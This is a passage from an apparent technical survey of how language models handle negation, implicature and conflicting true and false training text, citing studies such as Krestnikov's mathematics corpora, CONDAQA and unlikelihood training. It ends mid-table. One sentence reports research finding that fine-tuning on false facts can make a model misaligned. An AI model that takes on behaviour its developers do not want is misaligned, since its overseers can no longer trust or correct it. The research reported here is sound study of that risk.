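A model trained from scratch on the list could learn what the denial literally says, but not that a denial usually hints at more than it says. If it were trained on the negated newspaper instead, it would learn that writers mention a resignation when nobody has called for one, whereas they actually mention it when somebody has.

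Fine-tuning could lead to another mistake, because a pretrained model has already been trained on ordinary newspapers and may treat "the minister did not open the hospital" as a sign that she had been due to open it. The events denied in the negated counterpart are the ones that the original reported, so these signs hint at what the original said. A model that relies on them could give the same answers as one that ignores "not", as in the atlas example.

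Asking whether the minister opened the hospital and whether anyone expected her to would help to tell these models apart. A model that has learned the literal content should answer "no" to the first question, and one that has also learned the habit should answer "yes" to the second. A model that ignores "not" will get the first wrong.

### "Some" and "not all"

Words that differ in strength cause a further mismatch. "All the students passed" is stronger than "some passed", so a speaker who says "some" suggests that not all did. Negation reverses the order of strength. "None passed" is stronger than "not all passed", so a speaker who says "not all" suggests that some did. A listener would therefore take either "some passed" or "not all passed" to mean that some students passed and others failed.

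"Some passed" and "not all passed" convey nearly the same thing in the original, but their negations in the counterpart, "none passed" and "all passed", are opposites. A cruder script that only inserts "not" has the reverse problem. It turns "some students passed" into "some students did not pass", and both suggest a mixed result.

A test can deal with this by marking each answer against two keys, one for entailment and one for implicature. Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, built a collection of more than 25,000 sentence pairs that works this way for implicatures. These are some of its patterns:

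| First sentence | Second sentence | Logical key | Pragmatic key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some passed | Not all passed | Undecided | Follows |
| Not all passed | Some passed | Undecided | Follows |
| Some passed | All passed | Undecided | Contradicts |
| None passed | Not all passed | Follows | Contradicts |
| Not all passed | All passed | Contradicts | Contradicts |

The last row is a control. The keys agree there, and a model that ignores "not" will fail.

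Jeretič and colleagues tested a version of BERT fine-tuned on a large general collection of inference questions. It answered the control questions for "some" and "all" almost perfectly. Where the pragmatic and logical answer keys differed, 55% of its answers matched the pragmatic key, 36% matched the logical key and 9% matched neither. It inferred "not all" from "some" more readily than "some" from "not all", and its answers were generally less pragmatic when a sentence contained a negation.

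The fine-tuning data contained very little to teach the model these inferences. In a sample of 200 pairs, at least two of three expert annotators agreed on an implicature in only three. Jeretič and colleagues therefore think the model probably drew on its pretraining, since people write ordinary text for readers who make such inferences. That would be evidence that prediction can teach a model what speakers suggest as well as what they state. But it didn't do so reliably. The same model treated "good" and "excellent" as synonyms, and did the same with "or" and "and", so neither key was much use for those words.

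Researchers could use the same two keys after training on a negated corpus. If the training text contains "not all of Ada's pupils passed", the answer to "Did all of them pass?" is "no" on both keys. The answer to "Did any of them pass?" is "can't tell" on the logical key and "yes" on the pragmatic one. The text could also say that not all of another teacher's pupils passed, then add "in fact, none of them did". The answer to "Did any of them pass?" would then be "no" on both keys, but a model that merely associates "not all" with "some" might well still answer "yes".

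### Questions about what a denial implies

Most denials in real text do not involve words like "some", and working out what they imply takes knowledge of the world. Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović (2022), in *CONDAQA*, collected 14,182 questions about what denials in Wikipedia passages imply. According to one passage, Benjamin Disraeli claimed grand ancestry although his father's family was "of no great distinction". The question is whether he would have been flattered by a biography that explored his middle-class upbringing.

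Crowdworkers also rewrote each passage in three ways:

- The paraphrase keeps the meaning, for instance by replacing "uncommon" with "rare".
- The scope edit changes what the negation applies to. In a passage about a ban on selling alcohol and on carrying it outside the home, the edited version bans only the sales.
- The affirmative edit removes the negation, and the crowdworkers adjusted the rest of the passage to fit.

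The scope edit changed the correct answer for about 71% of the questions, and the affirmative edit did so for about 78%. A model counts as consistent on a question only if it answers correctly for the original and all three edits. The best model was a 3-billion-parameter version of UnifiedQA, a question-answering system, fine-tuned on the training questions.

| Measure | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
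| Accuracy | 73.26% | 91.94% |
| Right on all four versions | 42.18% | 81.58% |
| Right on original and paraphrase | 72.80% | 93.65% |
| Right on original and scope edit | 55.68% | 86.49% |
| Right on original and affirmative edit | 57.22% | 88.22% |

The model trails people by about 19 points in accuracy and 39 in consistency, but the accuracy gap alone could explain the consistency gap. If errors fell independently on the four versions, consistency would be accuracy raised to the fourth power, or about 29% for the model and 71% for people, a gap of about 43 points. The human scores are also higher because Ravichander and colleagues mostly kept test questions on which at least four of five annotators agreed.

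The model did much worse on the two edits that usually change the answer than on the paraphrase, which should not change it. In 1,080 cases where removing the negation changed the right answer, the model changed its answer only 43.52% of the time. Ravichander and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that models are somewhat sensitive to negation, but the model gave the same answer to both passages in most of these cases. They also report that it rarely had trouble when a scope edit didn't change the answer. These results come from 2022 models reading a passage in the prompt, so they don't measure what a model learns from denials in its training text.

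### Correct answers and false sentences

Few people write that lions do not live in the ocean, because few people would think that they do. In *Say What You Mean!*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested whether the scarcity of such statements affects language models. They took 4,000 statements about everyday things, half of them true and half false, and presented each to a model both as a question, such as "do lions live in the ocean?", and as a list of keywords, such as "lion, located at, ocean", from which the model had to write a true sentence.

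Models often answered "no" to the question and then wrote "lions live in the ocean" from the keywords. These are the results for the false statements, with ten worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | Correctly answered "no" | Wrote a negated sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 11 billion parameters | 80.8% | 28.2% |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-002) | 84.7% | 61.4% |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-003) | 79.5% | 73.6% |
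| ChatGPT | 85.7% | 78.4% |

The second column counts sentences that contain a negation. Checking for a negation agreed with human judgements of truth in 95 of 100 cases. The original GPT-3 was an exception. Given ten examples, it negated 79.8% of the false statements but also got most of the true ones wrong.

Chen and colleagues blame reporting bias, the tendency of people to write down some kinds of fact far more often than others. People rarely write down what is not the case, so a model that builds a sentence from keywords tends to produce an affirmative one. "Yes" and "no" answers are probably more evenly balanced in text, so the question form does not have this problem.

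They also found that word association affected the models' accuracy. Three of the best models did worst on false statements whose keywords appeared together most often in a sample of real text, and best on true statements whose keywords did. For example, "worm" and "bird" often occur together, and models tended to write that worms can eat birds.

The evidence for association is fairly direct, but the evidence for reporting bias is weaker because Chen and colleagues changed the examples in the prompt rather than the training text. The models wrote more true denials when more of the examples were negated. This shows that their lean towards affirmative sentences is easy to shift, but it does not show where it came from.

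Wason's result suggests another reason for the difference. Asking whether lions live in the ocean raises the possibility that they do, so a denial is a natural reply, whereas a list of keywords doesn't raise that possibility. But half of the ten examples in the prompt were negated sentences, which showed that denials were acceptable.

### Where current models stand

By 2026 the strongest models easily handled the textbook implicature, in which "some" suggests "not all". *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on 271 implicatures, including 46 uses of "some" from recorded telephone calls. People recognised the "not all" implicature every time, and so did Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.

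Two other models, however, scored perfectly without seeing what the speaker had said. A statement like "not all places nail them for tax" is likely to be true, so a model can accept it from general knowledge alone. Artificial corpora about invented people avoid this problem because the model has no reason to favour either answer beforehand.

Performance was much worse on other implicatures from the telephone calls, such as the suggestion that a couple play golf near their home because they live close to a course. People recognised 78% of these and the best model 60%. The researchers then added a sentence that explicitly denied the implicature and checked whether each model became less confident in it. Explicit denials worked better than a more indirect retraction, but outside the "some" items they still often failed to lower confidence. This may be partly due to the scoring, since a model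 that never accepted the implicature starts with low confidence in it, which can't fall much further.

The result can also depend on how the model is tested. Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested small models from the Flan-T5 and Qwen2 families on 60 pairs of words such as "good" and "excellent". One method compared the probabilities of "the movie is not excellent" and "the movie is excellent" after "the movie is good", and the other asked the model which of the two it could conclude. Scores from the two methods were only weakly related. The Qwen2 models hardly ever favoured the implicature ("not excellent") under the first method, but in some cases they almost always favoured it under the second.

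Neither extreme is easy to interpret. The first method puts the negated sentence at a disadvantage because it is longer. A cooperative speaker who has already suggested that a film isn't excellent also has little reason to add that sentence. In the second method, as Cho describes it, the implicature was always option 1, so a model that preferred the first option would also have scored well.

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which tends to make them more literal. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, asked models whether a speaker who says "some boys play" believes that not all boys play. In 30 of 40 open models, reasoning lowered the rate of "yes" answers for "some" or of the corresponding answers for "or". For GPT-5, more reasoning lowered the rate for "some" by about 21 percentage points.

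The change happens partway through the reasoning. When Kou and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, at different points and forced an answer, it accepted the implicature 36% of the time with no reasoning, 52% after 128 tokens and 1% at the end. Those final answers score near zero on the pragmatic key, which counts accepting the implicature as correct, but are nearly perfect on the logical key. More reasoning did not make the models worse at understanding in general, since it improved larger Qwen3 models' performance on figurative language.

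The pattern has exceptions. Two versions of DeepSeek-V4 accepted the implicature of "some" more often with reasoning than without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did too when the choice was between "yes" and "no", but its acceptance rate was slightly lower with reasoning in a three-way choice about whether the implicature followed from the sentence.

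## Training on correct and incorrect answers to the same problems

Most of the corpora described so far contain only statements that can all be true together, but web text contains wrong answers and contradictions. A negated statement is one kind of wrong answer, so experiments on mixed text give some idea of what to expect from the contradictory-pair design, in which one corpus contains both a statement and its negation.

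Krestnikov (2026), in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, trained models from scratch on correct and incorrect mathematics. He later retitled the preprint *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, replaced its main measure, and withdrew some of its claims. The results below come from the revised version unless stated otherwise.

The main corpus has 5,000 problems, and each appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. One problem is to simplify 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x, which gives 2x + 15. Krestnikov produced the wrong solutions in two ways:

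- With random errors, a program makes a plausible slip at one step, so the answer might come out as 2x + 11.
- With a consistent false rule, the program makes the same mistake in every problem of a given type. For example, it multiplies only the first term in a bracket, so 3 × (2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5 and the answer is 2x + 5.

Anyone who knows the false rule can predict the wrong answer exactly, but nobody can predict a random slip.

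### The share of the correct answer

To measure how strongly a model favours the correct answer, Krestnikov lists every wrong answer that the error-making program could have produced for a problem and calculates

share = p(correct) / (p(correct) + the sum of p(wrong) over all the listed wrong answers)

Suppose a model gives the correct answer, 2x + 15, a probability of 0.30 and gives four wrong answers 0.12, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04. The wrong answers add up to 0.30, so the correct answer's share of the total is 50%. Half of the solutions in the training text are correct, so a model that only copies the training frequencies scores 50%, however it divides the rest among the wrong answers.

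When the errors in the incorrect solutions were random, a GPT-2-style model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, meaning it assigned the correct answer about 1.4 times as much probability as all the wrong ones combined, even though it was trained on correct and incorrect solutions equally often. Smaller models did not favor the correct answer, scoring 18.6% with 3.5 million parameters, 31.6% with 12 million and 44.1% with 26 million.

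Small models can get these low scores without preferring errors, because a model that cannot do the algebra gives some probability to wrong answers it has never seen, and all of them count against it. Krestnikov estimated the size of this effect in a related set of problems by training models on correct solutions only. These models should have scored 100%, but the largest scored 99.7% and the smallest only 64%. A share below 50% can therefore reflect poor mathematics, but a share above 50% is harder to explain that way.

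With consistent false rules, the correct answer's share was between 43.5% and 48.8%. Part of the shortfall came from length, because the wrong answers were about half a character shorter on average and each extra character tends to lower an answer's probability. Among problems whose right and wrong answers had the same length, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%, close to what copying would give.

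Krestnikov found the same contrast in a second corpus, where each problem appeared only once, with either a correct or a wrong solution. The 86-million-parameter model scored 59.4% with random errors and 50.1% with consistent ones. In this corpus, the preference was already visible at 12 million parameters, where the model scored 57.6%.

The correct answer's share also exceeded its frequency in the training data when random errors outnumbered it. With four wrong solutions to every correct one, copying the training proportions would give the correct answer a 20% share, but its share was 36.1%, or 31.4% after the correction for length. The correct answer had no such advantage when the errors followed a consistent false rule. The smallest model ranked it above the false answer in only 27.8% of problems when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 9.6% when 80% did.

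The 59.0% was measured on problems in the training text, so it doesn't show whether the preference extends to new ones. In a separate experiment with new problems, the 86-million-parameter model scored 45.5% with random errors, and a model with 202 million parameters scored 48.5%. Only two models, both of a newer design called Qwen3, scored clearly above 50%. The one with 418 million parameters scored 56.8%, and the one with 474 million scored 54.9%. A GPT-2-style model with 413 million parameters scored 52.3% in one run and 50.1% in another, so design may matter as well as size.

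### Why pairwise accuracy misleads

The original version of the preprint relied on pairwise accuracy, which is the percentage of problems where the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than one particular wrong answer. This measure depends heavily on how many wrong answers there are, so a score of 50% does not necessarily mean the model is guessing.

Suppose half the training answers are correct and a program generates the other half by applying one of two false rules to each problem at random. A model that copies the training frequencies assigns a probability of 50% to the correct answer and 25% to each wrong answer. Its pairwise accuracy is then 100%, even though it has no preference for truth. With a single false rule, the correct and wrong answers each get 50%, so pairwise accuracy is at chance.

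Krestnikov tested this with the smallest model and up to ten false rules:

| False rules | Each wrong answer's probability if the model copies frequencies | Pairwise accuracy | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 47% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 25% | 79% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 83% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 10% | 86% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 5% | 90% | 38.7% |

Adding a second false rule raised pairwise accuracy from 47% to 79%, but the correct answer's share stayed at about 48%. The model had only split the same probability between two wrong answers instead of giving it all to one. With ten rules, pairwise accuracy suggests a strong preference for truth, but the correct answer's share is the lowest in the table.

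Random errors have the same effect, because they also allow several wrong answers. With random errors, the smallest model's pairwise accuracy was about 72% and its share was 18.6%, so pairwise accuracy made the preference look about four times as large as it was. At 86 million parameters, pairwise accuracy was 87.4% and the share was 59.0%.

Pairwise accuracy can exaggerate small differences even when there is only one wrong answer. If 60% of the solutions follow a false rule and a model copies that frequency perfectly, it gives the correct answer a probability of 40% but always ranks it below the false one, so its pairwise accuracy is zero. Copying should therefore produce steep falls on this measure, like those to 27.8% and 9.6% reported above, and these falls don't mean that the models had rejected the correct mathematics.

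### The withdrawn explanation

The first version of Krestnikov's paper explained the results by compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because predictable text takes fewer bits to record. One set of correct rules covers every correct solution, while random errors must be recorded separately for each problem. A consistent false rule, however, is as compact as the correct one. The paper therefore proposed that models favour answers from the more compact system, and so favour correct answers only when the incorrect ones are harder to compress.

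If this explanation is right, the correct answer's advantage should grow with the number of false rules, because storing the corpus takes more bits. When a program picks among the rules at random, the stored corpus has to record which rule it used for each problem. With two rules, this takes one bit per problem, or 5,000 bits for the corpus. With ten rules, it takes 3.3 bits per problem, or about 16,600 bits. Pairwise accuracy seemed to confirm the prediction, but the share did not rise.

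Krestnikov got a similar result from another series of corpora, in which the false answers took progressively longer to describe. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share was 55.6% for the simplest version, then 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% for the more complicated ones. He withdrew the claim that models favor the truth more as falsehood becomes harder to compress. He now treats compression as the motivation for the experiments and a possible interpretation of the contrast between random and consistent errors, not as something the experiments measured.

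The 55.6% is also an exception to the main result. A single false rule usually left the models without a preference. The simplest corpus in the series had a single, partial false rule, but the correct answer got more than half of the probability at every model size, with a high of 63.0% at 12 million parameters. Each problem in this corpus had only one wrong answer, so dividing probability among several wrong answers can't explain the preference.

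Whether the model can predict the wrong answer from the problem seems to matter more than the length of the false rule. Krestnikov tested this with wrong answers that differed from the right ones by one of ten fixed numbers. A digit calculated from the problem determined which number to use, so a model could in principle learn to predict each wrong answer. The correct answer's share was about 43% with this rule, compared with about 55% when the errors were unpredictable. When the choice of number depended on two or three digits, the models learned the rule less well and the share returned to roughly 50%.

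This supports the idea that predictability matters, but a model that had learned the rule and copied the training frequencies should score 50%, not 43%. The trained model gave the correct answer nearly twice the probability of the wrong answer that the rule selected, so the rest of the probability must have gone to other wrong answers on the list. Krestnikov suggests that the models may have been less confident of the correct answer. The two corpora also contained different problems, so the comparison is not exact.

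A false system can remove the preference for truth without being logically consistent. In one corpus, every sum was one too high and every subtraction two too low, so 5 + 3 = 9 but 9 − 3 = 4, and adding and then subtracting 3 doesn't lead back to 5. The smallest model's pairwise accuracy, which is informative here because each problem has only one wrong answer, was still 49%. "Consistent" in these experiments therefore means that the same kind of problem always leads to the same kind of mistake.

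### Swapped names in Wikipedia

An effect of random errors is harder to show in ordinary prose. Krestnikov trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs in which a program had replaced names and other details, either at random or consistently. With consistent replacements, pairwise accuracy was between 45.9% and 48.7%, so the models did not favor the original paragraphs.

With random replacements, pairwise accuracy was about 70%. This doesn't show a preference for the truth, because a copying model would score near 100%. There are so many possible replacements that each is very rare, so the original would win almost every comparison.

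The share did not solve the problem. The paragraphs Krestnikov used to measure it had an average of 2,764 possible wrong versions. Even models trained on the unaltered paragraphs gave the original only 1.7% to 5.6% of the total, when they should have given it nearly all. The Wikipedia experiment therefore fits the finding that consistent errors leave a model without a preference, but it provides no evidence about random errors.

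### When errors cancel out

Pairwise accuracy is a poor measure of how much probability a model gives to the truth, but the number of competing errors affects what the model writes. A program that always picks the most likely continuation will choose a correct answer that has a 50% probability over ten wrong answers that have 5% each.

Krestnikov found a difference of this kind when the 86-million-parameter models wrote their own solutions:

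| Type of problem | Correct after training with random errors | Correct after training with a consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiation | 79.5% | 56.5% |
| Factoring | 70.4% | 38.3% |
| Solving equations | 61.0% | 45.7% |

*Transcendence* (2024) describes the same process as a majority vote among the people who wrote the training text. Its main experiment trained a model on chess games by players up to a certain skill level to test whether the model could outplay them. The paper also proves that a model can outperform an expert who makes mistakes uniformly at random. To do so, the model has to generate text at a low temperature, which makes likely continuations even more likely.

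For example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares each probability, and the program then rescales the results to add up to one. If a correct answer has a probability of 50% and ten wrong answers have 5% each, squaring gives 0.25 for the correct answer and 0.0025 for each wrong one, so rescaling raises the correct answer's probability to 91%. If a single wrong answer has the other 50%, both answers stay at 50%.

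A vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters share. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) distinguishes independent errors, which can average out, from shared biases, which a model trained on many people may amplify. A false rule applied consistently is a shared bias in this sense, and so are the errors in a corpus whose writers all negate the same facts.

### Text with different sources

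In Krestnikov's main corpus, nothing in a problem indicates whether a correct or incorrect solution will follow. Real documents often contain such evidence, because an author who has made one mistake may well make another.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained small models on texts that each made two factual claims, such as one about the capital of France and one about Churchill's nationality. In some texts both claims were correct, and in the others both had random answers. When the first claim is wrong, a model can therefore predict the second better by assigning less probability to the answer it has memorised.

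If a proportion r of the texts are true and there are very many possible answers, this saves

H(r) = −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r)

bits of information on the second answer. The saving is one bit if half the texts are true but only 0.08 bits if 99% are. Even at 99%, the models learned the distinction. They memorised the facts quickly and then, more slowly, came to represent true and false texts differently enough for a simple classifier to tell them apart.

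"True" here means the answer that the training text usually gives. Because the false answers were random, the true answer was the only one that kept recurring. If false texts had instead used the same wrong answer every time and been equally common, a model could still have learned that there were two kinds of text. But it could not have told which kind was true, because the two would have been symmetric, as in the duality argument.

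To show that falsehoods cluster in real text, Ravfogel and colleagues looked at events that annotators had marked as certainly true or certainly false in news articles. About 2.1% were false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. This evidence is weaker than it seems because such labels normally record whether the article presents an event as having happened. The resignation in "the minister did not resign" would be labeled certainly false even if the article was accurate, so the figures may mainly show that denials cluster.

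*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) tested whether a model can use a source's record on one topic to judge its reliability on another. A model was trained from scratch on equations written by several simulated authors, who differed in how often they were right. The training data showed new authors using only some of the arithmetic operations. When the truthful authors had enough in common to form a recognisable group, the model gave the right answer more probability for authors with a better record. Otherwise, the results varied a lot.

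Larger pretrained models also give similar weight to two conflicting accounts with equal support. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on conflicting biographies of invented people, attributed to two groups of invented newspapers. When other biographies supported both groups equally often, the model preferred each version about half the time. It preferred one group's version more often when that group agreed with the majority in other biographies. They also found that a model could favour one version because of its style, for example preferring a newspaper report to a novel.

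Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, examined what happens inside models trained on such conflicts. They continued training four pretrained models on biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had two biographies that disagreed about one fact, such as the person's university. They estimated what each model would predict if its computation stopped at an earlier layer.

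In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, predictions became steadily more confident until about layer 40, whether or not the training text contained conflicts. In the last few layers, a model trained without conflicts became more confident still, while one trained with them became uncertain again. Pham and colleagues found no single mechanism for handling contradictions and suggest that separate parts of the network may store the competing facts. If so, the model has learned both statements without representing them as incompatible, although the evidence for this is indirect.

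### What to expect from negated text

None of these experiments trained a model on a corpus that contains every statement and its negation equally often, but Krestnikov's results suggest that such a model should show little or no preference for the original statements. Each statement has one standard negation, so the corpus would resemble the one with a consistent false rule. If a program instead gave each country a different wrong capital every time, the model might favor the true capital, because only that answer would recur.

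The same reasoning applies less directly to the two-model design, because each model trains on only one version, so the statements and their negations never compete for probability. Still, the results suggest that a set of statements isn't harder for a model to learn just because the statements are false.

One weakness of the analogy is that a false rule in mathematics gives a specific wrong answer, whereas "the capital of France is not Paris" doesn't name another capital. A model trained on both this sentence and "the capital of France is Paris" may therefore still answer "Paris". A test that counted this answer as a preference for truth would actually be measuring how strongly the model associates Paris with the capital of France.

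The two versions of the atlas also have more in common than correct and incorrect algebra do. Someone who multiplies out brackets wrongly does a different calculation, but both versions of the atlas link Paris with France. A model can learn that link from either version and then only has to learn how often "not" appears. Storing two opposed atlases may therefore be much easier than storing two systems of algebra.

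Another difficulty is that facts about named people, such as "Ada is tall", need not imply anything else, whereas the correct answer to a new algebra problem follows from rules. If everyone is either tall or short, there is also only one possible wrong answer, so random errors are no harder to predict than consistent ones once a model has identified a statement as wrong. To compare random errors with consistent negation, researchers would need attributes with several values.

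Length would also matter more. In Krestnikov's corpus, a difference of about half a character noticeably affected the share. Adding "not" and a space makes a sentence four characters longer, which lowers its probability regardless of whether it is true.

Models might regain a preference for the truth if their training text let them check one statement against another. In the first version of the preprint, Krestnikov added observations to the solutions. For example, the false rule predicted 40 items, and the text then reported a count of 50. The models still showed no preference for correct solutions, perhaps because the rule was always wrong in the same way, so they could learn the correction too. Building checks into longer tasks raised the smallest model's pairwise accuracy from 47.2% to 70.9%, but he did not measure the share for these tasks.

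### Contradicting what a model already knows

Krestnikov's main models started with random weights, so they had no earlier knowledge for the false answers to contradict. By contrast, a pretrained model fine-tuned on a negated atlas has already learned that Paris is the capital of France.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on false facts can make it misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways its developers do not want. The effect also occurred when the false facts were realistic. The researchers chose 12 recent events whose true outcome the model already strongly favoured, and wrote training texts that gave a false outcome for each. Some texts contained instructions to answer as if the false outcome were true, and others described a world in which it had happened.

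Models may also retain surprising false statements longer. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) found that models remembered invented facts that conflicted with common knowledge through tens of thousands of further training updates, but forgot mundane facts and jumbled text sooner. A model might therefore retain a denial of a famous fact longer than a denial of an obscure one, though the study used whole paragraphs of specific false claims, not bare negations.

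*In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025) gives a reason to test unrelated knowledge as well. The researchers trained GPT-2 models on 2,000 facts, then on 1,000 new ones, and finally on 1,000 statements that contradicted the new ones. The last step badly damaged the models' memory of the original 2,000 facts, which were unrelated to the contradictions. A model fine-tuned on negated text could therefore answer a question about Paris incorrectly because it had forgotten the fact, without having learned anything from the word "not". Questions about facts that the negated text never mentions would help detect this.

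## Training signals that mark one of two opposed statements as false

Ordinary training raises the probability of whatever the text contains, whether or not it is true. Kassner and Schütze's BERT separated true sentences from false ones perfectly once it had labels for both. Several later methods also add a signal that one of two opposed statements is wrong, and most of them improve scores on negation tests. But a model can often respond correctly to such a signal by detecting the word "not", without connecting it to the rest of the sentence.

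### Lowering the probability of the wrong word

Unlikelihood training penalises a model for predicting a particular word. Hosseini, Reddy and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, applied it to negation in three steps:

1. A program negates a sentence using grammatical rules, so "Humans have a rational soul" becomes "Humans do not have a rational soul". A native speaker checked 100 of these negations and accepted 94.
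2. The program chooses a word that makes the negated sentence contradict the original, in this case "soul", and replaces it with a blank.
3. BERT receives the original sentence followed by the negated one, and training lowers the probability of "soul" in the blank.

If p is the probability that BERT gives to the chosen word, the penalty is

loss = −log(1 − p)

The penalty is 1.61 when p is 0.8 but only 0.11 when p is 0.1. It marks "soul" as wrong without indicating the right word, so the probability taken from "soul" can go to any other word.

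Each training example includes the original sentence because most sentences in Wikipedia are not general truths. "He did not advocate navigational improvements" is true of many people, so "improvements" is wrong only when paired with a sentence stating that he did advocate them. To keep BERT from losing what it had learned, Hosseini and colleagues also trained it on other examples to match its own earlier predictions, a technique called distillation.

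They tested the result on Kassner and Schütze's negated cloze questions, which they had not used in training. The error is the percentage of questions on which the model's first answer is the word that would be right without "not". These are averages over the four sets of questions:

| Model | Error on negated questions | Correct on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 9.0% | 17.1% |
| Distillation only | 8.0% | 17.2% |
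| Unlikelihood without the original sentence | 8.1% | 17.3% |
| Unlikelihood with the original sentence | 3.9% | 17.3% |
| BERT-large | 9.2% | 19.4% |
| BERT-large, unlikelihood at a high learning rate | 7.7% | 15.7% |

The error fell to about 4% with no loss of factual knowledge. The distillation-only result suggests that most of the improvement came from the penalty. The original sentence probably helps because BERT tends to copy from it, which gives "soul" a high probability and therefore a large penalty to learn from. Without the original sentence, that probability is often already small. The method didn't help BERT-large at lower learning rates, and the high rate damaged its knowledge of ordinary facts.

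The error rate is a generous measure, since even an unrelated word like "carrot" would count as correct. After training, BERT completed "iOS is not developed by" with "Microsoft" instead of "Apple", which is a sensible change. But it completed "Charles Nodier did not die in" with "vain", which is grammatical but has nothing to do with where he died. The cloze questions also include no sentences like "Ada, who is not a guide, is [blank]", so they can't detect a model that avoids its usual answer after any "not".

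Questions about whether one sentence follows from another are a harder test. Accuracy on negated questions rose from 65.5% to 74.5% for a small collection, but by less than two points for two much larger ones. Hosseini and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on so many inference questions overwrote what BERT had learned about negation.

### Recognising the real next sentence

*Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* takes its training signal from consecutive sentences in Wikipedia. In next-sentence polarity prediction, the model receives one sentence and predicts whether the next contains a negation. For example, "The weather report showed sunny skies" might precede "But it didn't stay that way". In a related task, the model receives two sentences and predicts whether the second is the real continuation or a version that a program altered by adding or removing a negation. After "The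 computer screen stayed blank", the real continuation is "It didn't display any images" and the altered one is "It displayed some images".

The researchers also tried having GPT-4 and Llama 2 reverse the sentences, but the models kept changing other words to preserve the meaning. The researchers therefore used grammatical rules, which worked on 96 of the 100 sentences they checked.

Polarity prediction lowered BERT-base's average error on the negated cloze questions from 10.5% to 4.4%, and the continuation task lowered it to 2.4%. The paper cautions that a model could reach zero error by answering at random after "not".

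The stronger evidence comes from CONDAQA, the collection of questions about Wikipedia passages that crowdworkers had edited to change or remove a negation. All the models then trained on CONDAQA's own questions:

| Model | Accuracy | Right on all four versions |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 48.2% | 2.4% |
| with polarity prediction | 56.1% | 16.9% |
| with the continuation task | 57.3% | 17.6% |
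| RoBERTa-large | 64.9% | 29.6% |
| with polarity prediction | 67.3% | 33.5% |
| with the continuation task | 68.0% | 34.0% |

Both tasks also raised BERT-base's accuracy by about two points, but its consistency stayed below 4%.

Part of the improvement may come from models giving more weight to negation words, which requires very little understanding. The researchers tried a version of the continuation task in which the program only added negations, so the altered sentence always contained a negation and the real one never did. A model could answer just by detecting "not", yet this training still improved every model except BERT-large. Both adding and removing negations worked better, which is consistent with the models also learning how a negation fits its context.

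The models mostly kept their general ability after training. Their scores on ordinary cloze questions stayed within 1.65 points of the original models' scores, except when RoBERTa was trained on both tasks together. In that case, RoBERTa-large's score on the Wikidata questions fell from 15.5% to 3.7%.

### Moving a sentence away from its negation

Negated sentences cause a different problem for text encoders, which turn each sentence into a list of numbers so that a search engine can compare sentences by meaning. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) found that one strong encoder, MPNet, placed "Global warming is real" closer to "Global warming is a hoax" (similarity 0.81) than to "There is no doubt that global warming is real" (0.78).

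They had GPT-3.5 write four negated and two hedged versions of each of about 31,000 sentences. A hedged version adds uncertainty, as in "I will probably go to school". The negations vary more than those a simple rule would produce. One replaces a plane that is flying with a plane that is grounded. Training then minimises

−log( e^sim(q, h) / (e^sim(q, h) + the sum of e^sim(q, n) over the negated sentences n) )

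where q is the original sentence, h is a hedged version and sim is their similarity. The loss falls as the hedged version moves closer to the original and the negated ones move away. Afterwards, the similarity to the "hoax" sentence was 0.39 and the similarity to the "no doubt" sentence was 0.85.

The average score on four negation tests rose from 32.1 to 54.2 after training. In one of these tests, the encoder ranks two documents for each of two opposed queries. It got both rankings right 8.1% of the time before training and 40.6% afterwards. Guessing would get both right 25% of the time. An encoder that ignores negation will tend to rank the same document first for both queries, which would explain why the score before training was below chance.

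The average score over 56 general datasets fell only from 58.8 to 57.1, but within that average, ordinary retrieval fell from 43.1 to 35.8. Some drop in retrieval is unsurprising, because someone who searches for a claim may well want documents that deny it.

Truong and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to say whether two sentences have opposite meanings. Its average on the negation tests rose from 66.9 to 77.2, but its score on school mathematics problems fell from 75.4% to 67.1%. Most of the mistakes they examined were wrong calculations in correct equations. They conclude that training for negation can harm arithmetic, but they did not train a comparison model on unrelated yes-or-no questions, so any narrow fine-tuning might have had the same effect.

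Contrastive training makes an encoder more sensitive to negation. However, similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot represent a one-way entailment, such as "good" implying "not bad".

### Labelled sentences and unfamiliar forms of negation

Labelling sentences as true or false is the most direct signal. García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023), in *This is not a Dataset*, generated 381,300 labelled sentences from WordNet, a database of relations between words. About two thirds contain a negation. They made the false affirmative sentences mainly by replacing one of the related words with an unrelated one. The table gives the accuracy of Vicuna, a chat model with 13 billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning on about 268,500 of the sentences:

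| Example | Usual label | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
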